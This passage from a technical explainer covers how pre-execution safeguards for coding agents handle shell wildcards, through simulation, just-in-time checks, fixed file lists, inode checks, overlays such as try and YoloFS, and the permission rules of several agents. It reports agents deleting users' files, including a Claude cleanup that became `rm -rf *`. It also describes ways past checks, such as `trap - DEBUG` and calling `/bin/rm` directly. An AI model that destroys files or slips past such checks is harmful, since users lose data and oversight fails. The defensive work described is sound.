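`tar xf` unpacks the archive, which contains `readings.tmp`, `results.tmp` and `readme.txt`. Before the line runs, `*.tmp` matches only `build.tmp`, so the check predicts one deletion. When the line runs, `tar` adds its three files, Bash expands the pattern, and `rm` deletes `build.tmp`, `readings.tmp` and `results.tmp`. The agent can recover the last two from the archive, unless the line also deleted the archive, as `rm data.tar *.tmp` would. If the archive also contained a `build.tmp`, `tar` would by default overwrite the existing one. The check would still predict the correct name, but `rm` would delete the archive's copy rather than the file the check had found.

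Other commands cause the same error in different ways:

| Proposed commands | `*.tmp` before the run | What `rm` deletes |
|---|---|---|
| `tar xf data.tar; rm *.tmp` | `build.tmp` | `build.tmp` `readings.tmp` `results.tmp` |
| `git switch release; rm *.tmp` | `build.tmp` | `build.tmp` `fixture.tmp` |
| `for d in . old; do (cd "$d" && rm *.tmp); done` | `build.tmp` | `build.tmp`, then `old/draft.tmp` |
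| `shopt -s dotglob`, then `rm *.tmp` on the next line | `build.tmp` | `build.tmp` `.cache.tmp` |

`git switch release` changes the files that Git tracks to match the branch `release`. If that branch includes a test file called `fixture.tmp`, Git writes it into the directory just before `rm` runs. In the loop, Bash expands the same pattern twice, once in the current directory and once in `old`, which contains `draft.tmp`. (Bash expands a wildcard in the `for` list itself only once, before the first pass, so `for f in *.tmp` doesn't pick up files that the loop creates.) In the `dotglob` example the directory doesn't change, so comparing its contents before and after the first line would show no difference.

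The condition that Jiang and colleagues gave for TOCTOU holds in all four cases, because both the state and the command's target have changed by the time of use. For a wildcard, the state must include the shell's own state. Greenberg and Blatt's *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019), a mathematical model of how the shell behaves, includes the option settings, the locale and the working directory in that state. The proposed commands cause the change themselves, so the error does not depend on timing, as it would if other processes caused the change. It repeats every time the commands run from the same starting state, however fast the check is.

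### Returning "cannot tell"

The simplest answer is to expand a pattern in advance only if no earlier command can affect the result. The check can expand the pattern in `rm *.tmp; make`, because `rm` comes first. For `make; rm *.tmp`, it returns "cannot tell".

This needs a list of commands known not to change files, the working directory or settings, such as `pwd` and `echo`. Even these can change files if they have a redirection. In `echo done > status.tmp; rm *.tmp`, Bash creates `status.tmp` and `rm` then deletes it.

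A list of matches made before the commands run may not be accurate even as a minimum. In `mv *.tmp old; rm *.tmp`, for example, `mv` moves the listed files out of the current directory, so `rm` has nothing to delete there. A person must then decide whether to approve the command without a reliable list, and will have to do so often if the agent often joins commands.

### Simulating the earlier commands

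For some commands, a check can work out which files will exist afterward without running the command. `tar tf data.tar` lists an archive's contents without unpacking it. The check can add those names to the ones already in the directory and match `*.tmp` against the combined list, which gives the right three files. `git ls-tree --name-only release` lists the top-level entries that Git would put in place for the `release` branch.

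These predictions need command-specific rules. `tar` has options that unpack files into another directory or change their names, and Git can run a user's script after switching branches. If the line begins by downloading `data.tar`, the check has no archive to inspect yet. For `make`, the check would have to predict an entire build.

*Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, describes SaSh, a research system that simulates whole scripts. It uses symbolic execution, which follows a program's possible paths with symbols in place of unknown values. People write a short specification for each command of what it expects and what it changes if it succeeds or fails. For `rm`, the specification marks the named file paths as deleted in a model of the file system. A solver then determines whether any path through the script leads to a dangerous result.

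SaSh found 115 of 116 documented bugs in 61 scripts, and gave no false warnings about those bugs in the corrected versions. One bug was in an updater for Steam, the games service. A failed `cd` left `STEAMROOT` empty, and more than 340 lines later `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` became `rm -rf /*`. SaSh found this in 4.8 seconds. Another bug was in a one-line cleanup by Anthropic's model Claude, in which a failed `cd` led to `rm -rf *`.

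These results show that simulation can find a dangerous wildcard far into a script. However, SaSh doesn't list the files a wildcard will match, because it never reads the real directory. It replaces `*.tmp` with an unknown value standing for at least one word. It can therefore warn that a deletion might reach `/` or a home directory, but it can't determine whether `rm *.tmp` deletes one file or three.

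Several of its simplifications would also be unsafe in a pre-execution check. If SaSh has no specification for a command, it assumes that the command changes nothing, which is wrong for `./unpack.sh; rm *.tmp`. It simulates only three passes of a loop unless it can determine the loop's list in advance. It also assumes that commands succeed unless the script has an explicit condition such as `if` or `&&`. It would therefore assume that `cd` succeeds in `cd build; rm -rf *`, but the line is most dangerous when `cd` fails and `rm` runs in the wrong directory. Lazarek and colleagues chose these rules to avoid giving programmers too many warnings. A check that guards files should return "cannot tell" in the same situations.

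### Splitting the line

The agent's software can run `tar xf data.tar`, wait for it to finish, and only then check `rm *.tmp`, so it doesn't have to predict what `tar` will do. The archive's files are now in the directory, so the check finds all three names. Jing's command gate checks sequential statements separately, but this helps with a wildcard only if each check waits until the earlier statements have run.

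The parts of a command must all run in one persistent session. If the software starts a new shell for each part of `cd old; rm *.tmp`, the `cd` doesn't affect the `rm`, which deletes `build.tmp` from the wrong directory. The software also has to follow the operators between the parts. In `rm *.bak || rm *`, the second command should run only if the first one fails, which happens by default when no files match `*.bak`.

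Splitting can also make a harmless line delete files, since it has the same effect as replacing semicolons with line breaks. The earlier examples `shopt -s extglob; rm !(*.txt)` (with extglob off at the start) and `rm *.bak; rm *.tmp` (with failglob on) delete nothing as single lines but delete files when split. So the software should have the session's Bash parse the whole line first, and handle failglob separately.

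Some commands are hard to split. Cutting a loop at its semicolons leaves fragments that aren't valid commands, so the software would have to run the loop itself, making all the decisions a shell makes. In `tar xf data.tar & rm *.tmp`, the `&` makes `tar` run in the background while Bash continues to `rm`. The files that `*.tmp` matches then depend on which files `tar` has unpacked by that moment, so they can't be predicted however the line is split. Commands joined by a pipe (`|`) also run at the same time.

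### Checking while the shell runs

The remaining option is to let the real shell handle loops and conditions, calling the check just before each command. The most developed system with this structure is PaSh-JIT, a "just-in-time" version of PaSh, which Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues (2022) describe in *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization*. PaSh-JIT has to determine which files a command such as `grep` reads and writes before it can run the command in parallel.

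An earlier version of PaSh analysed scripts ahead of time and had the same difficulty as an early wildcard check. Kallas and colleagues describe a script that downloads an archive of books, unpacks it and processes each file in a loop. The files don't exist when the script starts, and the path to them depends on variables. An ahead-of-time tool must either give up on such scripts or make guesses that might break them. The earlier PaSh gave up, and couldn't run 30 of the benchmark scripts that PaSh-JIT later ran in parallel. In MIT CSAIL's *Faster computing results without fear of errors*, Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering professor who wasn't involved in the project, also attributed the difficulty of planning ahead to the shell's dynamic nature.

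PaSh-JIT first rewrites the script, replacing each command or pipeline that it might speed up with a call to its own code. The user's normal shell then runs the rewritten script, including its loops, conditions and assignments. At each call, control passes back and forth as follows:

1. PaSh-JIT saves the shell's state, including its variables, its options and the exit status of the previous command. It also turns off settings that could disrupt its own work, such as `set -e`.
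2. It sends the original command and the saved state to a compiler, which runs as a separate process for the whole script. The compiler expands the command's words using the current state and tries to produce a parallel version.
3. PaSh-JIT restores the shell's state.
4. The shell runs the parallel version, or the original command if the compiler failed.

Restoring the state exactly includes restoring the previous command's exit status, which the next command may need to read. If that status was 47, running `(exit 47)` would restore it, but would also end the script if `set -e` is on. PaSh-JIT instead puts `(exit 47)` in the condition of an `if` statement, where a failure doesn't end the script, and puts the next command in both branches so that it runs either way.

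For `tar xf data.tar; rm *.tmp`, the shell would call a check built this way once before `tar` and again before `rm`. By the second call, `tar` has extracted its files and any earlier change to the shell's settings has taken effect. In a loop, the shell would call the check on every pass.

### How well does PaSh-JIT work?

Kallas and colleagues ran PaSh-JIT on 408 tests from the POSIX shell test suite. It matched Bash on 406, and the other two differed only in the exit status after an error. It also gave the correct output and exit status for all 82 benchmark scripts. They concluded that it could replace a non-interactive shell without any risk of breaking scripts. But Nick (2022), in *Parallelization of shell scripts for 'configure' etc*, reported that version 0.8 of PaSh crashed immediately on a configure script, which prepares software for compilation. He traced a crash to a variable in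 a redirection, `>&$fd`, which occurred even when the command was in a branch that never ran. He said he might have installed PaSh incorrectly. Still, a good test score doesn't guarantee that every real script will work, and a check needs a safe response when its own code crashes.

To measure the overhead, Kallas and colleagues ran `echo hi` 100 times in a loop. Bash took 0.008 seconds and PaSh-JIT took 4.7, or about 47 milliseconds per call. A language model takes much longer than that to write a command, but the calls would add almost eight minutes to a loop over 10,000 files. Much of the potential overhead was in expansion. The group considered keeping a second Bash process to expand each word, but this would have been slow, though accurate, so they wrote a Python routine instead. In a version without the long-running compiler process, the routine cut the loop's time from 59 seconds to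 15.

The routine handles most forms of variable, plain `~` and quoting, but its description doesn't mention matching file names. A wildcard check could use PaSh-JIT's structure, but it would still need one of the matching methods described earlier.

A check would also need to respond differently to failure. PaSh-JIT is designed for speed, so when its compiler can't handle a command, it runs the original. This happened in most of the 3,304 calls during the POSIX tests, and only 713 produced parallel code. A safeguard that followed the same rule would run the commands it couldn't analyze. Kallas and colleagues mention safety monitoring only as a possible future use.

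Bash also has a built-in way to call a check before each simple command:

```
shopt -s extdebug
trap 'check_command "$BASH_COMMAND"' DEBUG
```

`check_command` stands for a shell function that receives the command's text before expansion. If the function returns a non-zero status, Bash skips the command. The trap covers loops without rewriting the script, but a proposed command can remove the trap with `trap - DEBUG`. Neither the trap nor PaSh-JIT's rewriting automatically covers wildcards in a separate script that the command starts, such as `./clean.sh`, so the check has to apply the same method to that script or return "cannot tell".

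### Refusing a command partway through

Checking commands one at a time means that the earlier ones have already run when the check refuses a later one. If it refuses `rm *.tmp` after `tar xf data.tar`, the only result is some extra files. This line is riskier:

```
systemctl stop app; rm *.log; systemctl start app
```

`systemctl` stops and starts background services on Linux. When a line stops a service, deletes files and then restarts the service, a check that refuses the deletion and abandons the rest of the line leaves the service down. Skipping only the deletion would let the service restart. But in `cd old; rm *`, skipping only a refused `cd old` would run `rm *` in the wrong directory. Abandoning the rest of the line is the safer default, because later commands may depend on the refused one.

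An initial check of the whole line can prevent some of these partial runs. In `make; rm -rf /*`, no likely result of `make` would justify the deletion, so the check can refuse the line before anything runs. In *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025) propose a similar combination for shell scripts. Their design analyses as much as possible in advance, and a monitor stops the script if it is about to do something dangerous that the analysis couldn't rule out. They acknowledge that monitoring the data passing between commands adds overhead and detects errors later. Often, only the late check can list the files that a wildcard after `tar` or `make` will match.

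After refusing a command, the software should tell the agent which commands have already run. Otherwise the agent may correct the last command and resubmit the whole line. Unpacking an archive twice usually does little harm, but a command such as `cat app.log >> notes.txt` would add the log to the notes a second time.

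## How can the files that were checked be made the files acted on?

A check may find that `rm *.log*` matches `app.log` and `app.log.1`, but both the matching names and the files they refer to can change before the command runs. To handle this, software can control which names the program receives, or run the command in a way that lets the software undo its changes.

### Expanding the pattern again

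The smallest change is to expand the wildcards again just before the command runs and compare the result with the approved list of matches. If the two lists are the same, the software starts the command. Otherwise, it discards the approval and asks again.

This shortens the check window from the time a person takes to answer to the few milliseconds before the shell's own expansion.

In a busy directory, however, the lists rarely agree. If a new matching file arrives every 10 seconds on average and the person takes 40 seconds to answer each prompt, the lists agree 1.8% of the time, so the person would answer about 55 prompts on average before the command ran. For `rm`, the software can also accept a list that has become shorter, but it can't do this for `mv *`, where losing one name can turn an error into an overwrite.

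The comparison also misses a replaced file, such as `app.log.1` after log rotation, and still leaves an attacker a short window.

### Running the fixed list

A fixed list is a match list written into the command as literal names, so that the shell doesn't expand the pattern again. After expanding `rm *.log*` in the example directory, the software runs this instead:

```
rm -- ./app.log ./app.log.1
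```

These words contain no wildcards, so Bash passes them to `rm` without reading the directory. If log rotation creates `app.log.2` while a person is deciding, `rm` won't delete it, however long the decision takes, because that name isn't in the command. But `rm` still deletes whatever file has one of the listed names when it runs.

The file names come from the directory, so anyone who can create a file there can choose text that ends up in a shell command. A file called `a;reboot;.tmp` matches `*.tmp`, and if the software pasted that name into the command without quotes, the shell would run `reboot`. If a file were named `*.tmp`, the shell would expand the unquoted name as a wildcard again. To prevent both problems, the software should put every name in single quotes and write each single quote inside a name as `'\''`.

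Starting the program without a shell avoids quoting. In Python, `subprocess.run(["rm", "--", "./app.log", "./app.log.1"])` passes exactly those words to `rm`. This doesn't work for a command with a pipe, a redirection or a shell function. In a persistent Bash session, the software can instead expand the pattern into an array with `files=(*.log*)`, check the array's contents, and run `rm -- "${files[@]}"`.

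Both `--` and `./` stop a program from reading a file name as a flag, but either can change the result. `echo` prints `--` as text. `tar cf logs.tar *.log*` stores a file as `app.log`, but adding `./` before the pattern makes `tar` store it as `./app.log`. The software must therefore choose the form that suits each program.

The rewritten command also has to follow the shell's rule for a pattern that matches nothing. Bash by default leaves such a pattern as literal text, so if no files match, `rm -f *.bak` becomes `rm -f -- '*.bak'`. The quotes prevent the pattern from being expanded again, so a backup created after the check isn't deleted.

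### Long lists

Linux usually limits a program's arguments and environment to about 2 MB in total, and any single argument to 128 KiB. If the software runs commands through `bash -c`, the whole command line is one argument, so about 5,000 quoted 20-character names, separated by spaces, reach the 128 KiB limit. The original `rm *.tmp` would have worked on the same files because its command line is short and bash passes each name to `rm` as a separate argument.

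The usual solution is `xargs`, a program that reads names from its input and passes them to another program:

```
xargs -0 -r rm --
```

The software writes each name to the input of `xargs`, followed by a NUL byte, and `xargs` runs `rm` as many times as necessary. The `-r` option stops GNU `xargs` from running the command with no names when the list is empty. Running `rm` several times is harmless, but `tar cf logs.tar` would overwrite the archive on each run and keep only the last batch. GNU `tar` can read a NUL-separated list directly with `--null -T`.

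### Doing it by hand

A person at a Bash prompt can replace a pattern with a fixed list of files before running a command. With the cursor just after the pattern, Ctrl-X followed by `*` replaces it with the matching names, and Ctrl-X followed by `g` displays them without changing the line, according to GNU's *Some Miscellaneous Commands*. In *Need bash glob to be expanded and keep it ready in the*, Wooledge (2021) quotes Andreas Kähäri's example of twenty files, `file1` to `file20`, and the command `rm file[0-9]`. Ctrl-X followed by `*` replaces the pattern with nine names, `file1` to `file9`, and nothing runs until the person presses Enter.

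Two related shortcuts are less suitable. Alt-G adds a star to the end of the pattern before matching, so it can show files that the command wouldn't touch. Ctrl-Alt-E expands the rest of the line, including command substitutions, so pressing it can run code. Its documented steps include quote removal but not pathname expansion, so it could turn `rm '*.tmp'` into `rm *.tmp`, which deletes different files.

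### Why `rm -r` loses the guarantee

In `rm -r -- ./old`, the fixed list contains one name, so `rm` still deletes any file that a build has added to `old` since the check. The software can keep the guarantee by listing the directory's contents and leaving out `-r`. If `old` contains `draft.tmp` and `2025/final.tmp`, the commands are:

```
rm -- ./old/draft.tmp ./old/2025/final.tmp
rmdir -- ./old/2025 ./old
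```

`rmdir` removes only empty directories, so if a file is added after the check, `rmdir` reports an error and leaves the file in place. Like `rm -r`, other programs that read directories themselves, such as `chmod -R` and `find`, can act on files added after the check.

### Checking the names after expansion

The software can also let the shell expand the pattern and check the argument list that results. One way is to put a small script called `rm` in a directory that the shell searches before `/bin`:

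```
#!/bin/sh
check_args rm "$@" && exec /bin/rm "$@"
```

`check_args` stands for the check, and `"$@"` passes the same words on to the real `rm`, so they don't need quoting or a second expansion. The check doesn't have to predict the shell's settings or the effect of earlier commands such as `tar`.

A command can bypass this script by naming `/bin/rm` directly. Intercepting `execve`, the request that starts a program, prevents that. OpenAI's *codex-shell-tool-mcp* describes an experimental tool with a modified Bash that intercepts each request and checks with a server whether to allow it. According to *shell escalation*, part of the documentation for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the server can run the program inside the sandbox (a restricted environment), run it outside the sandbox, or deny it, in which case the wrapper prints an error and exits. A small patch adds the same kind of interception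 to zsh. A modified shell covers only the programs it starts itself. If a Python script starts `rm`, the request doesn't pass through the shell, so the operating system would have to intercept it.

A check at this point no longer sees the pattern, so a rule such as "ask before any wildcard deletion" can't work here. The check can compare the list with the directory and notice that it includes every visible file, but even that fails for a loop:

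```
for f in *; do rm "$f"; done
```

The loop starts `rm` once per file, so a limit of ten files per command would never apply, even though the loop could delete thousands. The check has to count files across calls.

An `execve` check misses changes that the shell makes without starting a program. In `echo done > *.log`, Bash itself empties the log, and `echo` is built into the shell. Zsh's optional `zsh/files` module makes `rm` and `mv` built-in commands too.

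### Checking that a name still refers to the same file

On Unix systems, a file has an inode number, which identifies it within its file system, and a device number, which identifies the file system. Renaming a file within one file system changes neither. In the log rotation example, suppose last week's `app.log.1` has inode 5001 and the current `app.log` has 5002. After rotation, the name `app.log.1` refers to inode 5002. If the approval recorded 5001, the software can detect the change and refuse to delete the file.

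The comparison still leaves a short gap because `rm` deletes by name. Another program could replace the file after the software has compared the numbers and before `rm` acts. FreeBSD has a system call, `funlinkat`, that deletes a name only if it still refers to a file the caller has open. Linux has no equivalent, but the software can do the deletion itself, in a different order:

1. Rename the file into a directory on the same file system where only the safeguard can write.
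2. Compare the device and inode numbers there, where no other program can replace the file.
3. Delete the file if the numbers match. Otherwise move it back, unless another file has taken its old name.

Comparing inode numbers can miss changes and can also raise false alarms. After a file is deleted, the file system may give its number to a new file, so a replacement can look like the original. The software can prevent this by keeping the checked file open while it waits, because the number then stays in use. A program can also write new results into `build.tmp` without changing its inode, so the software needs to compare the file's size and modification time, or a hash of its contents. False alarms occur when an editor saves by renaming a new copy, which gives the file a new inode each time, so the check fails for a document that the person would still recognise.

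Containers are another source of false alarms. Many of them use OverlayFS, which presents several directories as one. Linux kernel documentation warns that, without the `xino` option, a file's inode number may change even while the file system stays mounted.

According to its *exec approvals* documentation, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, ties an approval on a connected machine to the working directory, the exact argument list and, where applicable, the program's path. For scripts, it also makes a best-effort attempt to bind one file, and denies the run if that file changes after approval. Binding the argument list doesn't help if the approved list is `sh -c 'rm *.tmp'`, because the list contains the pattern rather than the files. Single-use approval, as with the one-shot credential in Jing's command gate, at least prevents the same pattern from running again later without new approval.

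### Trash directories and snapshots

Instead of predicting exactly what a command will delete, the software can keep the files recoverable. The simplest method replaces `rm` with a move:

```
mv -t "$trash" -- ./app.log ./app.log.1
```

`$trash` should be a new directory for each command, so that a later `app.log` doesn't overwrite an earlier one. On the same file system, the move takes almost no time, even for large files. If the command still contains the original pattern, it may also move an unlisted file to the trash, but the person can retrieve it. The method covers only deletions that go through the replacement. It doesn't save a file that `mv` or `>` overwrites, and it doesn't free disk space until somebody empties the trash.

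A snapshot records the state of a whole directory tree, so it covers overwritten files as well. Some file systems, including ZFS and Btrfs, can make one quickly. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* why these snapshots suit agents poorly. The snapshots combine changes from every program that writes to the tree, so restoring one can discard a person's own work along with the agent's mistake. They also work only if the files are already on one of those file systems.

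Git restores only files it tracks. Developers often configure it to ignore temporary files, logs and `.env`, which cleanup patterns tend to match. The agent can also delete the `.git` directory, where Git keeps its history.

### Running the command in an overlay

An overlay shows a command the real files but puts its changes somewhere else. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, describe `try`, a Linux tool that uses OverlayFS in this way. For `try sh -c 'rm *.tmp'`, it works as follows:

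1. `try` creates an empty directory for changes and lays it over the real files.
2. The inner shell expands the pattern and starts `rm`. OverlayFS records the deletion of `build.tmp` as a whiteout, a marker that hides the file from the command. The real file stays where it is.
3. `try` prints `build.tmp (deleted)` and asks whether to apply the change.
4. If the person agrees, `try` deletes the real file at each path that has a whiteout.

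The last step applies a list of recorded changes without expanding the pattern again. A `results.tmp` that appears during the review has no whiteout, so it isn't deleted. The person can also apply only some of the changes, which an ordinary approval prompt doesn't allow.

An older tool, `maybe`, blocks a command's changes and lists them, then offers to run the command again without blocking, according to its manual page (Kitt, 2016). If the command is a script containing `rm *.tmp`, the second run expands the pattern again and can delete files that weren't on the list.

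In `try rm *.tmp`, the person's own shell expands the star before `try` starts, so `rm` receives literal names when it runs in the overlay. If the pattern is inside a script or `sh -c` command that `try` runs, a shell in the overlay expands it.

Applying changes by path has the same weaknesses as a fixed list. If another file takes the name `build.tmp` during the review, `try` deletes the new file. `rm -r old` leaves one whiteout for the whole directory, so applying it also deletes any files that a build has since added to the real `old`. According to the Linux kernel documentation, OverlayFS's behaviour is also undefined if other programs change the underlying files while it is mounted.

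In an example from Lamprou and colleagues, a language model wrote a script to clean up the script's own directory. When the script is run from some paths, a `cd` fails and the deletion becomes `rm -fr /*`. With the tool `try`, the person sees `/home` and `/etc` listed as deleted and can discard all the changes. Users of `try` have also discarded the changes made by `chmod +x *` after seeing that it affected every file in the directory.

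`try` adds little delay for a person who is waiting anyway. An `echo` under it took 165 milliseconds, and five longer scripts written by ChatGPT took between 1.1 and 1.9 times as long as usual. Some commands behave differently inside it. They can't work on other users' files, and they can write to files marked read-only. Lamprou and colleagues designed it to guard against accidents, not programs that attempt to escape, and its project page warns against using it to run commands that a person doesn't already trust.

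The database company Turso offers a similar overlay, AgentFS, for coding agents. In one Turso example, an agent asked to remove `README.md` runs `rm README.md` and reports success, but the real file is unchanged.

### YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built a Linux file system for agents, YoloFS, after studying 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Agents wrote to or overwrote files in 44% of those cases and deleted them in 39%. Of the cases where the report said whether the person could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` without escaping the character, so the shell expanded it to the path of the user's home directory, and the command deleted that directory.

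Approval prompts often didn't help. In 80 of the 290 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command whose effect on files wasn't clear from its text. YoloFS therefore lets most commands run and shows their effects afterwards.

YoloFS covers every file the agent can reach and stages all changes, holding them back from the real files until the user commits them. When `rm` deletes `build.tmp`, YoloFS marks that path as absent in a table in memory and adds a record to a journal. When a program changes a file, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate store. The agent sees the changed files, while the originals stay unchanged.

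By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command by adding a marker to the journal. It then shows the agent which files the command created, modified, deleted or renamed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot, which Zhong and colleagues call travel. The journal keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can inspect them and the agent can restore them if it should not have gone back. Only the user can commit the changes or discard the whole session.

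This report gives the net effect of a command. For `tar xf data.tar; rm *.tmp`, it would list `build.tmp` as deleted and `readme.txt` as created. It would leave out `readings.tmp` and `results.tmp`, which exist neither before nor after the command runs.

YoloFS also commits by path, and a session can last for hours. If the agent deletes last week's log at `app.log.1` and log rotation then moves this week's log to that path, the commit deletes this week's log. Comparing inode numbers before each real deletion would catch this.

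### How did agents do with it?

To test whether agents notice damage, Zhong and colleagues prepared 11 small projects, each with a routine command that also did something destructive. In one, a cleanup script deleted the README and every `*.bak` file. In others, a linter deleted source files or an installer reset the configuration. The harmful step was in a single readable script in three projects, behind a Makefile or several scripts that called one another in five, and inside a compiled program without source code in the other three. The agents were not told to look for damage.

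Zhong and colleagues ran Claude Code with and without YoloFS, and compared it with three other coding agents:

| Setup | Agent undid the damage | Damage staged for the user | Agent asked the user first | Damage to real files | Command didn't run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
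| Gemini CLI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

In the linter task, Claude couldn't read the program's source, but it saw that the command had deleted two files, judged this unusual for a linter and went back to the earlier snapshot. In the three tasks where it accepted the damage, the changes fitted the stated purpose. For example, it saw that a deployment script had deleted the `src` directory and took this for normal deployment.

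The comparison with Codex is less clear than the project's summary suggests. YoloFS's *Benchmark methodology and results* reports that YoloFS caught the damage in all 11 tasks and Codex in none. But three of the 11 depended on a user rejecting the staged changes, and Codex also asked its user before every harmful run. Codex showed the command, while YoloFS shows the deleted files, which gives the user a better chance of noticing the damage. The experiment didn't measure whether real users would notice. It also used models from early 2026, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and newer ones may inspect scripts more carefully.

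A second test used 112 ordinary file tasks, including finding files by pattern and deleting them:

| Setup | Tasks completed | User decisions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS could undo changes to files inside the project, so it didn't prompt the user about those files. This halved the number of decisions for Claude Code but did not reduce it for Codex, which can write to project files from inside its sandbox and prompts the user only when a command has to run outside it.

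YoloFS added little delay. Reading and writing a large file took about as long as on ext4. In a test based on Linux kernel development, committing more than 100,000 files added 3.5 seconds, and the same work took 18% longer on OverlayFS than on YoloFS. Installation is a bigger obstacle, because YoloFS runs inside the Linux kernel and supports versions 6.8 and 7.0.

### What undo can't reach

An overlay can restore a deleted file, but it can't recall data that has left the machine. Consider a command that copies files to another computer:

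```
scp * backup:/srv/
```

With dotglob on, the pattern also matches `.env`, so `scp` copies the passwords in it to the other machine. Discarding the local changes afterwards doesn't remove them from that machine, just as it can't unsend an email or reverse a change to a remote database. `try` can block network access with its `-x` option, but then `scp` can't copy the files.

To protect secrets, YoloFS checks permissions when a program opens a file. The user can set a path to allow, deny or ask, or restrict only writing. If `.env` is set to ask, `scp` pauses when it tries to open that file, and the user sees the path and the kind of access. YoloFS denies access if the user doesn't answer. This works however the shell arrived at the filename. But YoloFS doesn't ask about files inside the project by default, so the user has to set a rule for `.env` first.

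A fixed list limits the transfer without such a rule:

```
scp -- ./app.log ./notes.txt backup:/srv/
```

This command sends only the two named files, even if other files appear before it runs. But if another program writes a password into `notes.txt` during the wait, `scp` sends the password too, so the software should also compare the file's contents with what the person approved.

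## How do today's coding agents treat wildcards, and what has been measured?

Several coding agents check shell commands before running them, and their makers document the rules. The documented rules apply to the command's text, so for `rm *.tmp` they can detect the star but don't list the files it will match. Jing's research gate does expand wildcards, and Jing has tested it in some detail, though on small sets of commands.

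### Codex applies its rules to the whole script

Codex runs commands in a sandbox, and a user can write rules for commands that need to run outside it. OpenAI's *Rules*, as it stood on 3 June 2026, describes the feature as experimental. Each rule specifies the first words of a command and whether to allow the command, prompt the user or forbid it. If several rules match, the strictest decision applies.

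Codex compares these rules with the argument list of the program it is about to start. When that program is a shell, the list contains `bash`, `-lc` and the full text of a script. If the script has only plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`, Codex splits it and judges each command separately. It doesn't split a script that contains `*` or `?`, a redirection, a variable, a substitution or a loop. In those cases it applies the rules to the whole invocation:

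| Script | What Codex compares with the rules |
|---|---|
| `make && rm build.tmp` | `make`, then `rm build.tmp` |
| `make && rm *.tmp` | `bash -lc "make && rm *.tmp"` |

If a user has allowed `make` and `rm build.tmp`, the first script can run outside the sandbox without a prompt. Neither permission applies to the second script, because its argument list begins with `bash`. OpenAI calls this handling conservative, which is accurate for saved permissions because Codex can't determine from the text what `rm` will delete.

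Users write the rules in Starlark, a restricted language similar to Python that the rules engine can run without touching the file system, so a rule can't depend on which files `*.tmp` matches. A user could still allow the exact argument list `bash`, `-lc`, `rm *.tmp`, which would approve the command every time the agent runs it.

Inside the sandbox, where Codex can write to project files, `rm *.tmp` can run without any rule allowing it.

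### Claude Code considers the program's flags

According to Anthropic's permissions documentation as of 31 October 2026, its coding agent, Claude Code, has a built-in list of commands that it treats as read-only, including `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `find` and `wc`, and normally runs them without a prompt. This also applies to commands with an unquoted wildcard, such as `ls *.ts` and `wc -l src/*.py`, if every flag the program accepts is read-only.

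Some flags of `find`, `sort`, `sed` and `git` write files or run other programs. In Manual mode, where the user rather than an automatic classifier reviews actions, Claude Code prompts the user if one of these commands contains an unquoted wildcard. Anthropic says this is because the wildcard could expand to a flag such as `-delete`, which can happen when a file's name begins with a hyphen.

The check doesn't look in the directory for file names that could be read as flags, so `sort *.txt` triggers a prompt even when every file has an ordinary name. Its decision doesn't depend on which files match. `wc` has no flag that could change a file, so the decision on `wc -l *` holds even if a new file appears before the command runs or the session has dotglob on. However, the check doesn't determine which files a command will read, which matters if some of them hold secrets.

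`rm` isn't on the read-only list, so `rm *.tmp` triggers a prompt in Manual mode unless a rule allows it. The example prompt in the documentation shows a short description, the command's text and the possible answers, but no list of files.

Claude Code checks redirections separately and requires the user to approve any `>` or `>>` whose target contains a wildcard. It would therefore prompt for the earlier `echo done > *.log`, which overwrites `app.log`, even though `echo` is on the read-only list.

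Claude Code always prompts the user before running a command longer than 10,000 characters, because its analysis doesn't parse anything longer. A fixed list of file names used in place of a wildcard would reach that length at about 430 quoted names of 20 characters each, far below the limit that Linux sets.

### A star in a rule doesn't mean what it means in the shell

In a Claude Code rule for shell commands, `*` stands for any text, including spaces. It has nothing to do with the files in a directory, and this has an odd effect on the following command:

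```
find . -name '*.tmp' -delete
```

Claude Code prompts before running a `find` command with `-delete`, even if the user has a broad rule such as `Bash(find *)`, because such rules don't cover `find` commands that delete files. If the command has no star, the user can approve it in advance by saving its full text as an exact rule, such as `Bash(find build -type f -delete)`. If it has a star, Claude Code treats the star as a rule wildcard instead of matching the text exactly, so it keeps prompting.

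The user then has to approve the command each time or write a hook, a program that Claude Code runs before it uses a tool. The repeated prompt is a nuisance but reasonable for this command, because `find` may delete different files on every run. A hook can return "allow" for a call that would otherwise prompt, so a user could also add a check there that expands the pattern.

Claude Code handles file paths more strictly in its file tools than in shell commands such as `rm`, which don't go through those tools. When a user permanently approves a path for a file tool, Claude Code escapes characters such as `*` and `[` so that the saved rule matches only that literal path. When a file tool later opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still resolves to the approved location.

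The research software that Fan and colleagues built has a similar division. Its file tools won't overwrite a file that the agent hasn't read in the current session, and they use a hash of the contents to detect changes by other programs. The version that gives the agent only Bash doesn't have those tools.

Other agents also have rules with wildcards, and the same characters can cover different commands. JetBrains' *Add commands to Action Allowlist*, dated 30 November 2026, describes the rules for its agent Junie. There, `*` matches any characters except a slash, and `**` matches slashes too. In the rules of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, `*` matches slashes as well. If a user saves `rm *.tmp` as an allow rule, the documented matching gives these results:

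| Command the agent proposes | Claude Code | Junie | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm build.tmp` | matches | matches | matches |
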